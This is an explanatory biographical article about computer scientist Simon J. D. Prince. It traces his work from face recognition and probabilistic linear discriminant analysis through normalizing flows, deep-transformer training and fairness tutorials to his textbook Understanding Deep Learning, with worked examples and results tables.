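# Simon J. D. Prince: computer vision, Borealis AI and "Understanding Deep Learning"

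## Computer vision research and the first textbook, 2002 to 2012

Simon J. D. Prince is a computer scientist who works on machine learning and computer vision, the study of how computers can extract information from images. He has written two textbooks, *Computer Vision: Models, Learning, and Inference* (2012) and *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023). According to his biography in *Tied Factor Analysis for Face Recognition across Large Pose Differences* (Prince, Elder and colleagues, 2008), he received his doctorate from the University of Oxford in 1999 for work on human stereo vision, then held research posts in Oxford, Singapore and Toronto. In Toronto he worked in the laboratory of James Elder, a vision scientist at York University, from February 2004 to August 2005, according to Elder's curriculum vitae. By March 2007 Prince was at University College London (UCL), where he was a senior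 lecturer in 2008 and still worked in September 2012. He later led research teams at Anthropics Technology, a British company with no connection to the AI laboratory Anthropic, and was a research director at Borealis AI in Montreal from 2019 to 2021. Borealis AI, now RBC Borealis, describes him as an honorary professor of computer science at the University of Bath.

### From stereo vision to surveillance cameras

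Prince started in biology. The *Simon Prince* page on Neurotree, a user-edited academic genealogy, lists two papers from 2002 on how neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys respond to horizontal disparity. This is the small shift between the two eyes' views of the same point, which the brain uses to judge depth.

By then he was at the National University of Singapore and working on augmented reality, in which a display adds computer-generated objects to the user's view of the real world. In *3D live*, Prince, Cheok and colleagues (2002) described a system that placed a live image of a distant person in the user's surroundings. Fifteen cameras stood around that person. Software took the person's outline from each video stream, computed a solid shape that fitted the outlines, and drew it from the user's viewing angle.

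Such an image stays in place only if the software tracks the user's camera position in every frame. In *Live three-dimensional content for augmented reality*, Farbiz, Cheok and colleagues (2005) used flat markers for this. Their system estimated the rotation and shift between marker and camera, generated the matching view of the live model and rendered it into the scene fast enough for interaction. Several other papers listed in *Simon Prince*, his entry in the dblp computer science bibliography, deal with the harder case of surroundings without markers.

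These were mostly problems of geometry. At York, Prince and Elder worked on a problem in which the visual evidence was weak. A camera that covers a whole public space records each person with too few pixels to show a face, and one that records enough pixels covers only a small part of the space. In *Statistical Cue Integration for Foveated Wide-Field Surveillance* (2005), Prince, Elder and colleagues sought to capture high-resolution pictures of faces from anywhere in a large, changing scene. "Foveated" refers to the fovea, the small central part of the retina that gives sharp vision. In *Pre-Attentive and Attentive Detection of Humans in Wide-Field Scenes* (2007), Elder, Prince and colleagues described how a low-resolution sensor searches the whole scene at once for people, and a movable high-resolution sensor then turns towards each candidate to check it.

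The low-resolution step is the hard one, because no single cue reliably picks out a person a few pixels tall. Elder and colleagues combined several simple cues with a probabilistic model, a description of data that gives each possible observation a probability. As a simplified example, suppose that one cue takes its observed value three times as often where there is a person as where there is none, and that another does so twice as often. If the cues are independent, together they favour "person" by six to one. Researchers get such numbers by learning, which means setting the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters) from example data. Inference means using the learned model to draw a conclusion about new data, here whether someone is standing at a given spot. Almost everything Prince published in the following years uses this vocabulary.

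### Why distances between faces mislead

The surveillance work led directly to face recognition. People who do not know a camera is there rarely look straight into it, but face recognition at that time depended on their doing so. Prince and colleagues noted in the 2008 paper that, in a 2002 trial of ten commercial systems on 87 people, the best system identified fewer than half of them when the head was turned 45 degrees between the two photographs being compared.

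Prince and his colleagues blamed the usual method for poor face recognition across poses. Most systems turned each face into a feature vector (a list of numbers), measured its distance from every stored face, and picked the nearest. But with most common features, a turn of the head changes these numbers more than a change of person does, so the profiles of two different people lie much closer together than the profile and frontal view of one person. Discarding the features that vary most with pose also hurts recognition, because those features carry a good deal of information about identity.

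In a talk at York, *Latent identity variables*, Prince (2007) instead proposed treating each image as the noisy product of an underlying cause, the identity of the person photographed. This identity, written *h*, is a latent variable, a quantity included in the model but never observed. Two images show the same person if the same *h* produced both.

The 2008 paper, which extended work from 2006, applied the idea to pose. Its model uses a separate linear transformation for each pose, but a person's *h* stays the same in every pose, which "ties" the poses together. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network researcher, suggested the name "tied factor analysis". On FERET, a standard face database, the model identified people correctly 92 percent of the time when matching frontal views with profiles. In an informal comparison, three people looked at 1,000 pairs of faces for a fifth of a second each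 and recognised 86 percent of the matching pairs, against 80 percent for the model at the same rate of false alarms. The gap is only a rough guide because the human and machine tests used different databases, but Prince and colleagues took it to mean that their system could not yet compete with people.

### Probabilistic linear discriminant analysis

Tied factor analysis had a crude account of why two photographs of one person in the same pose still differ: it treated every such difference as independent noise in each measurement. Prince and Elder (2007) improved on this in *Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis for Inferences About Identity*. Classical linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for the directions in which individuals differ most from one another relative to how much each individual varies. The probabilistic version, PLDA, writes both kinds of variation into an equation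 for the image:

x = μ + Fh + Gw + ε

Here x is the image as a vector of pixel values or other features, and μ is the average over all training images. The columns of the matrix F are directions in which people differ from one another, and h is a person's position along them, which stays the same in every picture of that person. The columns of G are directions in which images of a single person differ, for example through lighting or a slight turn of the head, and w is the position along them, which is new for each image. The remaining variation is ε, random noise with its own variance for each pixel. The prior distribution of both h and w, before any image is observed, is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction.

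Training has to find μ, F, G and the noise variances from a set of photographs sorted by person. The difficulty is circular. With h and w in hand, the parameters would be easy to estimate, and with the parameters in hand, so would h and w. Prince and Elder used a standard remedy, the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which starts from random parameters and alternates between two steps:

- With the parameters fixed, compute a probability distribution over h and w for each person, using all of that person's images together, since they share one h.
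- With those distributions fixed, choose new parameters that make the training images as probable as possible.

Each round makes the training data more probable under the model. After six rounds on frontal faces, moving along a column of F produced pictures that looked like different people, while moving along a column of G produced pictures of one person with slightly different pose and lighting. The algorithm's only information about identity was which photographs showed the same person.

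For recognition, the system compares two hypotheses about a pair of images: either they show the same person and share one h, or they show different people and each has its own. PLDA calculates the probability of the two images under each hypothesis by averaging over every possible value of h and w, weighted by probability. It does not estimate h for each image and check whether the estimates agree, because one noisy photograph is compatible with many identities, and choosing one discards the information about how uncertain the choice is. Prince and Elder wrote "Never estimate identity!" on a 2010 slide in *Bayesian Identity Clustering*. Some experimental evidence supports this advice, since the tied model of 2008 did worse when the researchers made it settle on a single estimate.

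Averaging over all values of h also keeps the "different people" hypothesis from having an automatic advantage. If the system instead picked the best-fitting h for each image, that hypothesis would always fit at least as well as "same person", because it could use two values of h rather than one.

Because the model is linear and its variables are normally distributed, the averages have an exact formula. Under both hypotheses, each image has covariance FFᵀ + GGᵀ + Σ, where Σ contains the noise variances. The covariance between the two images is FFᵀ if they show the same person and zero if they show different people.

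### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose a single number with average 0 describes each photograph. People's values differ with variance 4, and photographs of one person scatter around that person's value with variance 1. The number for any one photograph then has variance 5. The numbers for two photographs have covariance 4 if they show the same person and 0 if they show different people.

If two readings are both 2, the probability density of the pair is 0.0340 under "same person" and 0.0143 under "different people", a ratio of about 2.4 to 1 in favour of "same person". If both readings are 4, the densities are 0.00897 and 0.00130, and the ratio rises to about 6.9 to 1. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a match is 70 percent in the first case and 87 percent in the second. The probabilities differ even though the distance between the readings is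 zero in both cases, because a value of 4 is rare. Two different people would seldom both have it, but one unusual person would easily produce it in several photographs. An unusual feature shared by two faces is therefore stronger evidence of a match than a common one.

The same point holds when the two readings differ. The pair 2 and 4 still favours "same person" by 1.7 to 1, while the pair −1 and 1 favours "different people" by 1.3 to 1. Both pairs are the same distance apart, so no threshold on distance could give both answers.

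### Tests on the XM2VTS faces

Prince and Elder tested PLDA on XM2VTS, a database of 295 people photographed in four sessions. One experiment used almost unprocessed pixels, with 195 people for training and the other 100 for testing. PLDA beat every other method that Prince and Elder implemented for the comparison.

The headline result came from a different set-up. The researchers marked eight points on each face by hand, measured the strength and direction of edges around them, and built a separate PLDA model for each point. They trained on the first three sessions and tested on the fourth. From one image the system matched 294 of the 295 people correctly, and from three images it matched all of them. The paper sets these results beside published error rates for the same protocol:

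| Method | Images | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 1 | 33.9 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 1 | 11.9 |
| Bayesian | 1 | 11.5 |
| Unified subspace | 1 | 6.8 |
| Unified subspace with adaptive clustering and support vector machine | 1 | 1.0 |
| PLDA | 1 | 0.3 |
| Bayesian with Gabor features | 3 | 2.9 |
| PLDA | 3 | 0.0 |

The best competing method's 1.0 percent error rate amounts to about three misidentified faces, compared with one for PLDA. Prince and Elder warned against drawing strong conclusions when the difference may be a single face, and they thought the pixel experiment showed better how the methods compare. The pixel experiment is also preferable because the 295 people in the headline test also appeared in the training data, whereas a practical system has to handle people it wasn't trained on.

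Large changes of pose remained difficult. Across a 90-degree turn, plain PLDA scored about 20 percent on raw pixels and a tied version about 40 percent. The tied version reached 87 percent with edge features around hand-marked points, and 92 percent when it also used the positions of those points.

The same reasoning can be used to estimate how many people appear in a pile of unlabelled photographs and who is in each one. Each way of dividing the pile by person is a hypothesis, and PLDA can score any of them. A computer can check all 4,140 ways of dividing eight photographs, but there are about 10¹¹⁵ ways of dividing a hundred. For large piles, Prince and Elder started by treating every photograph as a separate person, then kept merging the best pair of groups until the probability stopped rising. They conceded that with a hundred photographs the answer was almost never exactly right.

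### Ioffe's earlier model and the use of PLDA for voices

Sergey Ioffe published a model under the name PLDA a year before Prince and Elder, in *Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Ioffe, 2006). Like theirs, it has one latent variable for the class of an object and another for the particular view of it, and it can recognise a class that was absent from training, given a single example. Prince and Elder's 2007 paper does not cite Ioffe's.

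Speech researchers adopted the method because voices pose the same problem as faces. Two recordings of one speaker differ with the microphone, the room and the words. A typical system reduced each recording to a vector of a few hundred numbers and used PLDA to decide whether two vectors came from the same speaker. According to *A Scalable Formulation of Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2013), a report from the Swiss research institute Idiap, PLDA had given state-of-the-art results for both faces and voices. Exact training had required inverting a matrix whose size grew with the square of the number of samples per person, and the report gave an equivalent calculation that avoided this. Neural networks have since taken over the conversion of recordings into vectors. Many newer systems just measure the angle between two vectors, but PLDA is still used, for instance in software that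 works out who spoke when in a recording.

### The 2012 textbook

Besides face recognition, Prince's papers at UCL covered topics such as outlining lesions in medical scans, dividing images into small regions and generating pictures of faces that do not exist. In face recognition, he continued to argue for the general approach. *Probabilistic Models for Inference about Identity* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2012), on which he was last author, again contrasted latent identity variables with distance-based methods. In his textbook of the same year, he extended the argument to all of computer vision.

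Cambridge University Press published the book, and Prince put the electronic version online for free. It has 600 pages, 359 colour figures and 201 exercises, according to its website (Prince, 2012, *Computer Vision*). The publisher describes its unifying theme as learning and inference in probabilistic models (*Computer Vision Models, Learning, and Inference*, 2012). In practice this means separating the model, the learning algorithm and the inference algorithm, which vision papers often mixed together. The model relates the image data to the property of the world to be estimated, such as the shape or class of an object. The learning algorithm fits the model's parameters to examples. The inference algorithm takes a new image and returns probabilities for the possible states of the world.

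A simple example from the book is skin detection, which means deciding whether each pixel shows skin. A suitable model has one probability distribution over colours for skin, another for everything else, and the proportion of pixels that show skin. Learning fits these to pixels that a person has labelled. Inference combines them by Bayes' rule. If a colour is six times as probable under the skin distribution as under the other, and one pixel in ten shows skin, the odds that a pixel of that colour shows skin are 6 × 1/9, or two to three, which is a probability of 40 percent. Each part can change without the others. One could use richer colour distributions, or model the probability of skin given the colour directly. One could also connect neighbouring pixels, so that a lone "skin" pixel on a brick wall is treated as less likely to be skin.

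Sweeney (2012) forwarded Prince's announcement of the book to a university mailing list as *New Computer Vision Textbook*. The outline in the announcement includes topics from Prince's earlier work, with shape from silhouette and augmented reality tracking among the applications and PLDA in chapter 18. The opening chapters cover probability and machine learning, and cameras first appear in chapter 14.

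The book's website carries praise from three prominent researchers. William Freeman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote that computer vision and machine learning had "gotten married and this book is their child". Richard Szeliski of Microsoft Research, who had written a well-known vision textbook, commended its principled approach. David Fleet of the University of Toronto said he had taught from draft chapters for more than two years.

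Prince later told RBC Borealis, in an interview about the book's successor, that the first textbook was "a deliberate attempt to steer the field" towards a common probabilistic formulation. It came out in June 2012. The AlexNet paper followed later that year and, he said, sent the field in a completely different direction.

AlexNet was a neural network, a function built from layers of simple adjustable units. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it at the University of Toronto to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, its five best guesses missed the correct category for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Within a few years most vision researchers had moved to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

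The book outline in Prince's September 2012 announcement includes a chapter on preprocessing but does not mention neural networks. Vision systems of the time used preprocessing to extract hand-designed features, such as measurements of edges, corners and textures, from an image before a probabilistic model processed it, whereas AlexNet learned its features from the pixels. Prince and Elder had written in 2007 that the choice of such hand-designed features largely determined performance. In their test across a 90-degree turn, switching from raw pixels to hand-designed features more than doubled the score.

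## The move to industry and Borealis AI

Prince joined the UCL faculty in 2005, taught computer vision, image processing and statistics, and directed the master's programme in computer vision, graphics and imaging, according to his biography in *Normalizing Flows* by Kobyzev, Prince and Brubaker (2019). He left in 2012, the year his first textbook came out, and then went into industry to apply AI to computer graphics software. By 2017 he was at Anthropics Technology, which makes programs for retouching portrait photographs.

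### From hand-built models to neural networks

PLDA and similar subspace models, which build an image from a few basic patterns, work for faces because the nose always falls on about the same pixels in aligned photographs. Bunches of bananas have no such layout, because the number of bananas varies and some hide others. Prince co-wrote *Modeling Object Appearance Using Context-Conditioned Component Analysis* (Turmukhambetov, Campbell and colleagues, 2015), which made the patterns depend on the shape of the object around each point. All the bananas in a bunch could then share one description of what a banana looks like. The researchers used the model to fill in missing parts of images and to transfer the appearance of one object to another. It was still a subspace model, like those in Prince's 2012 textbook.

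Two years later Prince was working with neural networks. The variational autoencoder has a latent variable, *z*, with the same normal prior as *h* in PLDA, but uses two networks in place of the matrices. A decoder turns *z* into an image, and an encoder estimates which values of *z* could have produced a given image. The average over *z* no longer has an exact formula when the decoder is a neural network, so training instead raises a lower bound on the probability of the images.

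Variational autoencoders tend to produce blurred pictures. In *Laplacian Pyramid of Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, Dorta, Vicente and colleagues (2017) addressed this by splitting each picture of a face into levels. They halved its size several times and kept the detail lost at each step, so adding it back to the smallest picture restored the original. One autoencoder learned the smallest picture, and a separate one learned each level of detail, given the coarser levels. A user could paint roughly on the small picture and have the networks add matching detail.

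Dorta and colleagues used 202,599 photographs of faces and kept a fifth of them for testing. At 128 by 128 pixels, their method's average error in reconstructing a face was 20.6 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, compared with 20.8 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. Yet four people who each judged 500 pairs of reconstructions chose the new method's picture 84 percent of the time, or 74 percent when they could also see the original, because pixel error hardly reflects the sharpness that people notice. The new method was worse at colours, however, and the faces it generated from scratch looked about as good as those from the ordinary autoencoder.

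### Normalizing flows

In 2019 Prince joined Borealis AI, the machine learning research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada. His first major publication there, the same year, was the review of normalizing flows, neural network models that, unlike variational autoencoders, give an exact probability for each observation.

A flow starts from a simple random quantity *z*, usually normally distributed, and applies an invertible function g to produce a realistic observation *y*. The inverse function, f, turns *y* back into *z*. The density of *y* then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

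p_Y(y) = p_Z(f(y)) · |det Df(y)|

The first factor is the density of the *z* that produced *y*. In the second, Df(y) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands or shrinks volume near *y*. For example, if *z* is standard normal and y = 2z + 1, the value y = 3 comes from z = 1 and has density 0.242 × ½ = 0.121. The density is halved because g doubles lengths, which spreads the same probability over twice the distance.

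Training adjusts the functions to make the observed data as probable as possible. It is hard to find functions that are flexible but also quick to invert and differentiate. Linear functions are no use alone, because they turn a normal distribution into another normal distribution. The number of operations needed to compute the determinant of a general matrix also grows with the cube of the matrix's size. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and 3,072 cubed is about 29 billion.

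Many flows avoid this lengthy calculation by making the matrix triangular, since its determinant is then the product of the entries on the diagonal. A coupling flow, for instance, leaves half of the values unchanged and feeds them to a neural network, which calculates how far to shift and stretch the other half. The step is easy to undo because the same network can recompute the shift and stretch from the unchanged half. The network can be as complicated as needed, since the flow never has to invert it. A full model stacks many such steps and changes which values stay fixed from one step to the next.

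Kobyzev and colleagues compared published results in bits per dimension, roughly the storage each colour value would need if the model were used for compression. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the score improved from 3.49 for RealNVP, an early coupling flow, to 3.08 for Flow++. They listed discrete data such as text among the open problems. An invertible function on a finite set can only rearrange the existing probabilities, so it cannot do the stretching that makes flows useful.

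### Deeper transformers for small datasets

Prince's other main paper from this period was about language. Current language models use a network design called a transformer, which computes how much each part of the input should influence every other part. Researchers usually adapted a transformer to a specialised task by taking a model already trained on a large amount of text, adding a simple layer or two on top, and continuing to train it on examples of the task. Adding more transformer layers should help with tasks that require reasoning, but researchers commonly believed that new layers needed a large dataset. In *Optimizing Deeper Transformers on Small Datasets*, Xu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argued that the difficulty of training new layers on small datasets came from the training procedure.

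Prince seems to have joined the project late. Xu, Yang and colleagues posted the first version in December 2020, and he is not among its seven authors. He is eighth of nine on the final version of May 2021.

Transformers are hard to train because every layer changes at every step, and in a deep stack the effects add up. Researchers usually limit this by starting with very small steps (warm-up), rescaling the numbers that pass between layers (layer normalization), and basing each step on a large batch of examples. But large batches often give worse results on new data when the dataset is small. An earlier method, T-Fixup, avoided warm-up and layer normalization by starting from weights small enough to limit the total change. It required control over the scale of the inputs, which researchers do not have when the inputs come from a pre-trained model.

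Xu and colleagues' method, DT-Fixup, measures the inputs instead:

1. Run all the training examples through the pre-trained model and record μ, the length of the largest vector that reaches the new layers.
2. Give the N new layers random weights in the usual way, then multiply most of them by 1/√(N(4μ² + 2μ + 2)).
3. Train with small batches, without warm-up and without layer normalization in the new layers.

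With 24 new layers and a typical μ of 10, the factor in the second step is about 0.01. The formula applies to layers with built-in information about how parts of the input relate, such as which column belongs to which table. For ordinary transformer layers, the factor is 1/(2μ√N).

One test was Spider, a set of 10,181 questions about 200 databases. The model has to translate each question into the database language SQL, for databases it has not seen in training. The researchers put new layers on top of RoBERTa, a pre-trained model with 24 layers, and averaged five runs at each depth:

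| New layers | Standard training: correct (%) | DT-Fixup: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| 4 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| 8 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
| 16 | 20.4 | 73.5 |
| 24 | 19.4 | 73.8 |
| 32 | 19.6 | 73.0 |

Standard training collapsed at 16 layers, but training with DT-Fixup still worked. There is less evidence that depth itself helps, because going from 8 new layers to 24 added about half a point, no more than the typical variation between runs. So most of the gain came from getting a moderately deep model to train properly.

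The best model, with 24 new layers, scored 70.9 percent on Spider's hidden test set and ranked first on the public leaderboard in May 2021, 0.4 points ahead of a model with extra pre-training for the task. The other test, ReClor, has 6,139 multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning from exams such as the LSAT. RoBERTa alone scored 56.2 percent. Four extra layers with standard training raised this to 58.2, and DT-Fixup raised it to 61.0. Every experiment ran on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Microsoft researchers cited the work in *DeepNet* (2022), which extended transformers to 1,000 layers.

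### Tutorials and the meaning of fairness

Prince told RBC Borealis that he also wrote blog posts there on subjects including natural language processing, bias and fairness, differential privacy (a way to protect individuals in a dataset) and SAT solvers (programs that look for ways to make a logical formula true). Some later became chapters of his second textbook. The company's page for *Optimizing Deeper Transformers on Small Datasets* lists an overview of large language models by W. Zi, L. El Asri and Prince.

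The first tutorial in the series is about bias and fairness, and its main example is lending. RBC Borealis traces bias to several sources. A group may have too few records for the model to learn its patterns, or the records may reflect past prejudice, such as lower pay for women. The type of model may also suit one group better than another. Deleting race or sex from the data rarely solves the problem, because a model can often reconstruct the deleted attribute from other data, such as an address.

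It is also unclear what a fair result would be. The tutorial compares three definitions, which for loans amount to the following:

- **Demographic parity:** the bank approves the same share of applicants in each group.
- **Equality of opportunity:** among people who would repay, it approves the same share in each group.
- **Equality of odds:** it does so both among people who would repay and among people who would default.

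Suppose 100 people from a blue group and 100 from a yellow group apply for loans, and 80 of the blue applicants and 50 of the yellow ones would repay. A bank with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people. This satisfies both kinds of equality but not demographic parity, since the approval rates are 80 and 50 percent. To achieve parity, the bank could approve 65 people in each group. It would then turn away 15 blue applicants who would have repaid and lend to 15 yellow applicants who would default.

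A better decision rule cannot remove the conflict. If a share *r* of a group would repay, and the bank approves a share *a* of those people and a share *b* of the others, its overall approval rate is *ar* + *b*(1 − *r*). Equality of odds requires *a* and *b* to be the same for both groups. If *r* differs between the groups, their approval rates can match only when *a* = *b*, which means that the bank is no more likely to approve people who would repay than people who would not.

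Real credit scores are imperfect and may be more accurate for one group than for the other. The bank can set a separate cut-off for each group so that it approves, say, 80 percent of those who would repay in both. But it may then lend to 10 percent of those who would default in one group and 30 percent in the other. Adding random noise to the more accurate scores can make these rates equal, but it makes decisions for that group worse. Two identical applicants could also get different decisions. RBC Borealis did not recommend any one definition of fairness.

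Different answers for identical applicants violate individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment whatever their group. Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), with Prince as last author, proposed a test for this in *fAux*. They train a second model to predict the protected attribute, such as sex, from the same data. If the small changes to an applicant's data that most affect the predicted sex also change the loan decision, the test flags the decision as unfair. On eight artificial datasets with known bias, the best version had an average precision of 0.82 to 1.00, where 1 means it ranked every unfair decision above every fair one. No rival exceeded 0.88 on any of them. The test did little better than guessing when the bias in the data was slight. Castiglione and colleagues also warned against relying too much on mathematical measures of fairness.

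### The neural tangent kernel

Later tutorials on the RBC Borealis site are more theoretical. One, which adapts a figure from Prince's 2023 textbook, explains the neural tangent kernel, a tool for predicting how a very wide neural network will learn. It starts with an experiment in which networks with 10, 50 and 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers learned the same ten data points. The total change in the weights between those layers was about the same each time, but the wider networks spread it over many more weights, so each weight changed less.

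In the limit of infinite width, the individual weights hardly move at all. The network's output is then very nearly a linear function of its weights, even though it remains a complicated function of its input. For a linear model with a squared-error loss (the loss being the number that training tries to make small), the whole course of training has an exact solution. If **r**(t) lists the errors on the training examples at time *t*, and training proceeds in very small steps, then

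**r**(t) = exp(−Kt) **r**(0)

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two examples is the dot product of two lists, each containing the derivatives of the network's output with respect to every weight for one of the examples. A large entry means that training on one example strongly changes the prediction for the other. In an infinitely wide network, K does not depend on the random starting weights, and for some designs it has a formula.

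Suppose there are two training examples, and K has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The part of the error that the examples share shrinks as e^(−3t), and the part in which they differ shrinks as e^(−t). At time 1, 5 percent of the first part and 37 percent of the second remain. Because the kernel sets these rates, a network learns some patterns much faster than others. If one of the rates were zero, that part of the error would never shrink, and the network could not fit the data.

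The linear approximation limits the theory. Under it, the derivatives act as features that are fixed before training begins, and training only adjusts the weight on each one. Networks of ordinary width also change their features as they learn, as AlexNet did.

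## The textbook "Understanding Deep Learning"

Prince left Borealis AI in 2021 to write a second textbook, *Understanding Deep Learning*. At the front of the free edition, he writes that he took 18 months completely off work for it and asks readers to buy a copy so that he might earn at least the minimum wage for that time (Prince, 2023). The book has 540 pages and 275 figures. Prince told RBC Borealis that, for a researcher, writing the book was like writing 50 conference papers in a row, only harder, because every idea has to come before anything that depends on it and the notation has to stay the same throughout. The chapters on transformers and variational autoencoders began as Borealis AI tutorials, and the chapter on normalizing flows is loosely based on the review he co-wrote in 2019.

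He wrote much of the book in public, linking to a draft on Reddit as SimonJDPrince and asking experts what was missing and beginners what they had found hard. The acknowledgements name well over a hundred people, including James Elder, his collaborator from Toronto. MIT Press published the book on 5 December 2023. The PDF is still free, under a licence that lets anyone share it with attribution but not sell it or distribute altered versions.

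Prince first taught a course from this material at the University of Bath, where Neill Campbell and Özgür Şimşek hosted him. The university's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* page lists him as an Honorary Professor of Computer Science, a title that British universities give to people outside their regular staff. *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023), the university's announcement of a public talk on 11 October 2023, already describes him as a professor of computer science there.

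### From a straight line to a bent one

The book has no proofs and almost no code. The main text of each chapter covers only the most essential ideas. Notes at the end of the chapter give the history and most of the references, and problems follow. Python notebooks on the book's website let readers try out the ideas. A second-year undergraduate in a quantitative subject should be able to follow the first 13 chapters, which run from basic training methods to transformers and networks for graph data.

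Prince told RBC Borealis that neural networks appear after only eight pages of technical discussion, whereas readers of other books may wait hundreds of pages. In those eight pages, he fits a straight line to 12 data points. The loss is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Two badly placed lines have losses of 7.07 and 10.28, and the best line has a loss of 0.20. Training starts from a random line and repeatedly changes its height and slope in whichever direction lowers the loss most steeply.

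A straight line cannot follow a curve, so the next chapter introduces a network with one input, *x*, and three hidden units:

y = φ₀ + φ₁a[θ₁₀ + θ₁₁x] + φ₂a[θ₂₀ + θ₂₁x] + φ₃a[θ₃₀ + θ₃₁x]

Each hidden unit computes a straight line and passes it through the function a, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The network then multiplies the three clipped lines by φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ and adds the results and φ₀ together. It has ten parameters.

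With the numbers from one of the book's examples, the units are a[−0.2 + 0.4x], a[−0.9 + 0.9x] and a[1.1 − 0.7x], and the output is −0.23 − 1.3 times the first, plus 1.3 times the second, plus 0.66 times the third. The first unit switches on when *x* rises above 0.5 and the second when it rises above 1. The third switches off at about 1.57. The output therefore bends at these three values and is straight in between:

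| Range of x | Units switched on | Slope of output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Third | −0.46 |
| 0.5 to 1 | First and third | −0.98 |
| 1 to 1.57 | All three | 0.19 |
| Above 1.57 | First and second | 0.65 |

Each slope is the sum of the contributions from the units that are on. In the first row, the slope is 0.66 × −0.7. The four slopes are not independent, because only three units produce them. Here the third slope is the sum of the first and the fourth.

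Each additional hidden unit can add one bend, so a single layer of D units gives up to D + 1 straight pieces, and it has 3D + 1 parameters. With enough pieces, the network can match any continuous curve over a limited range as closely as anyone likes. This is the idea behind the universal approximation theorem, which also holds for many inputs. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, and training may still fail to find it.

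### Stacking layers

If one layer is enough in principle, the case for more layers has to rest on efficiency or ease of training. Prince begins with efficiency, feeding the output of one network with three hidden units into another of the same size. As *x* increases, the first network's output zigzags across its range three times. The second network has three straight pieces over that range, and the combined function goes through them on each crossing, which makes nine pieces. Prince compares this to folding a sheet, where whatever the second network does at one point appears in every layer of the fold.

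Two networks joined in this way pass only a single number from one to the other. In a true two-layer network, every unit in the first layer feeds every unit in the second. Shiu (2024), in *PHY 835*, a physics course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison that uses the book, points out that this gives nine freely adjustable slopes between the layers, whereas the joined networks have to make theirs from six. The lecture also has general formulas. A network with K layers of D units can have up to (D + 1)^K pieces, and it has 3D + 1 + (K − 1)D(D + 1) parameters. With six hidden units the options are:

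| Arrangement | Parameters | Straight pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of six units | 19 | up to 7 |
| Two three-unit networks in sequence | 20 | 9 in Prince's example |
| Two full layers of three units | 22 | up to 16 |

The gap widens quickly. Five layers of ten units have 471 parameters and can produce up to 161,051 pieces. A single layer with about the same number of parameters has 156 units and can produce 157.

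These counts may overstate the advantage of depth. A network with 471 parameters cannot set 161,051 slopes independently, so most of the pieces are stretched or mirrored copies of others. *Shallow vs. Deep Networks*, a reader's notes that follow the book's treatment, concludes that the extra pieces help only if the function to be learned has similar symmetries or is a chain of simpler functions. Some functions need exponentially more units in a shallow network than in a deep one, but it is unclear how many real tasks involve such functions.

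### What Prince left out

Prince told RBC Borealis that most of his regrets about his 2012 textbook concerned material he had included, so he worried less about omissions this time. He gave a chapter to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. He left out neural differential equations and energy models because they need a lot of extra mathematics. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, gets one chapter, which he admits is superficial.

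His boldest omission was recurrent neural networks, which process a text one word at a time while keeping a running summary. They were the standard design for language before transformers, but Prince doubted that they would matter much by the time most people read the book. He has mostly been right, since current language models are built on transformers. However, newer designs such as Mamba also keep a running summary, and some developers combine layers of this type with transformer layers.

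### Why deep learning works

Prince wrote in the preface that the title is "partly a joke", because no one really understood deep learning at the time. He gave two reasons to be surprised that it works at all. The first is that modern networks divide their possible inputs into more pieces than there are atoms in the universe. A network with 100 inputs and a single layer of 500 hidden units has 51,001 parameters, very few by modern standards, yet it can create more than 10¹⁰⁷ pieces. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The second reason is that networks can learn from fewer examples than they have parameters. AlexNet, for example, had about 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million photographs.

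The penultimate chapter, "Why does deep learning work?", discusses why deep networks are so easy to train, why they do so well on new data, why they need to be so large, and whether they need to be deep.

Fitting a straight line is easy because its loss has a single lowest point, which every downhill path reaches. The loss of a deep network depends on millions of parameters and could have many low points where training would get stuck, but in practice large networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly. Simple patterns in the data cannot be the whole reason, because networks also fit photographs whose labels researchers have shuffled at random, leaving no pattern to find. One conjecture that fits the evidence is that a network with more parameters than examples has a huge family of roughly equivalent solutions, so training easily finds one. This does not cover very deep networks,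 which become harder to train again unless designers add shortcuts between layers or other remedies.

The shuffled labels make the second question harder to answer. A network that has memorised them can only guess the label of a new photograph, while the same network trained in the same way on the correct labels does well. Neither its size nor its ability to memorise can therefore explain its success on new data, since both are the same in the two cases.

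Two other phenomena that Prince discusses also conflict with the traditional advice to keep models small and stop training early. In double descent, the error on new data first falls as a network grows, then rises around the size at which the network can just fit all the training examples, and then falls again as the network grows further. In grokking, a network fits its training data early on but does well on new data only after much more training. A common explanation for double descent is that a larger network can represent functions that pass more smoothly between the training examples. It is much less clear why training tends to arrive at one of these smooth functions when many others fit the same examples.

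Researchers have found small networks inside large trained ones, which they call lottery tickets, that do about as well as the full network when trained alone from their original starting weights. A good solution therefore often needs only a fraction of the parameters, but the usual way to identify them is to train the large network first. The extra parameters may matter more for finding a good solution than for the solution itself.

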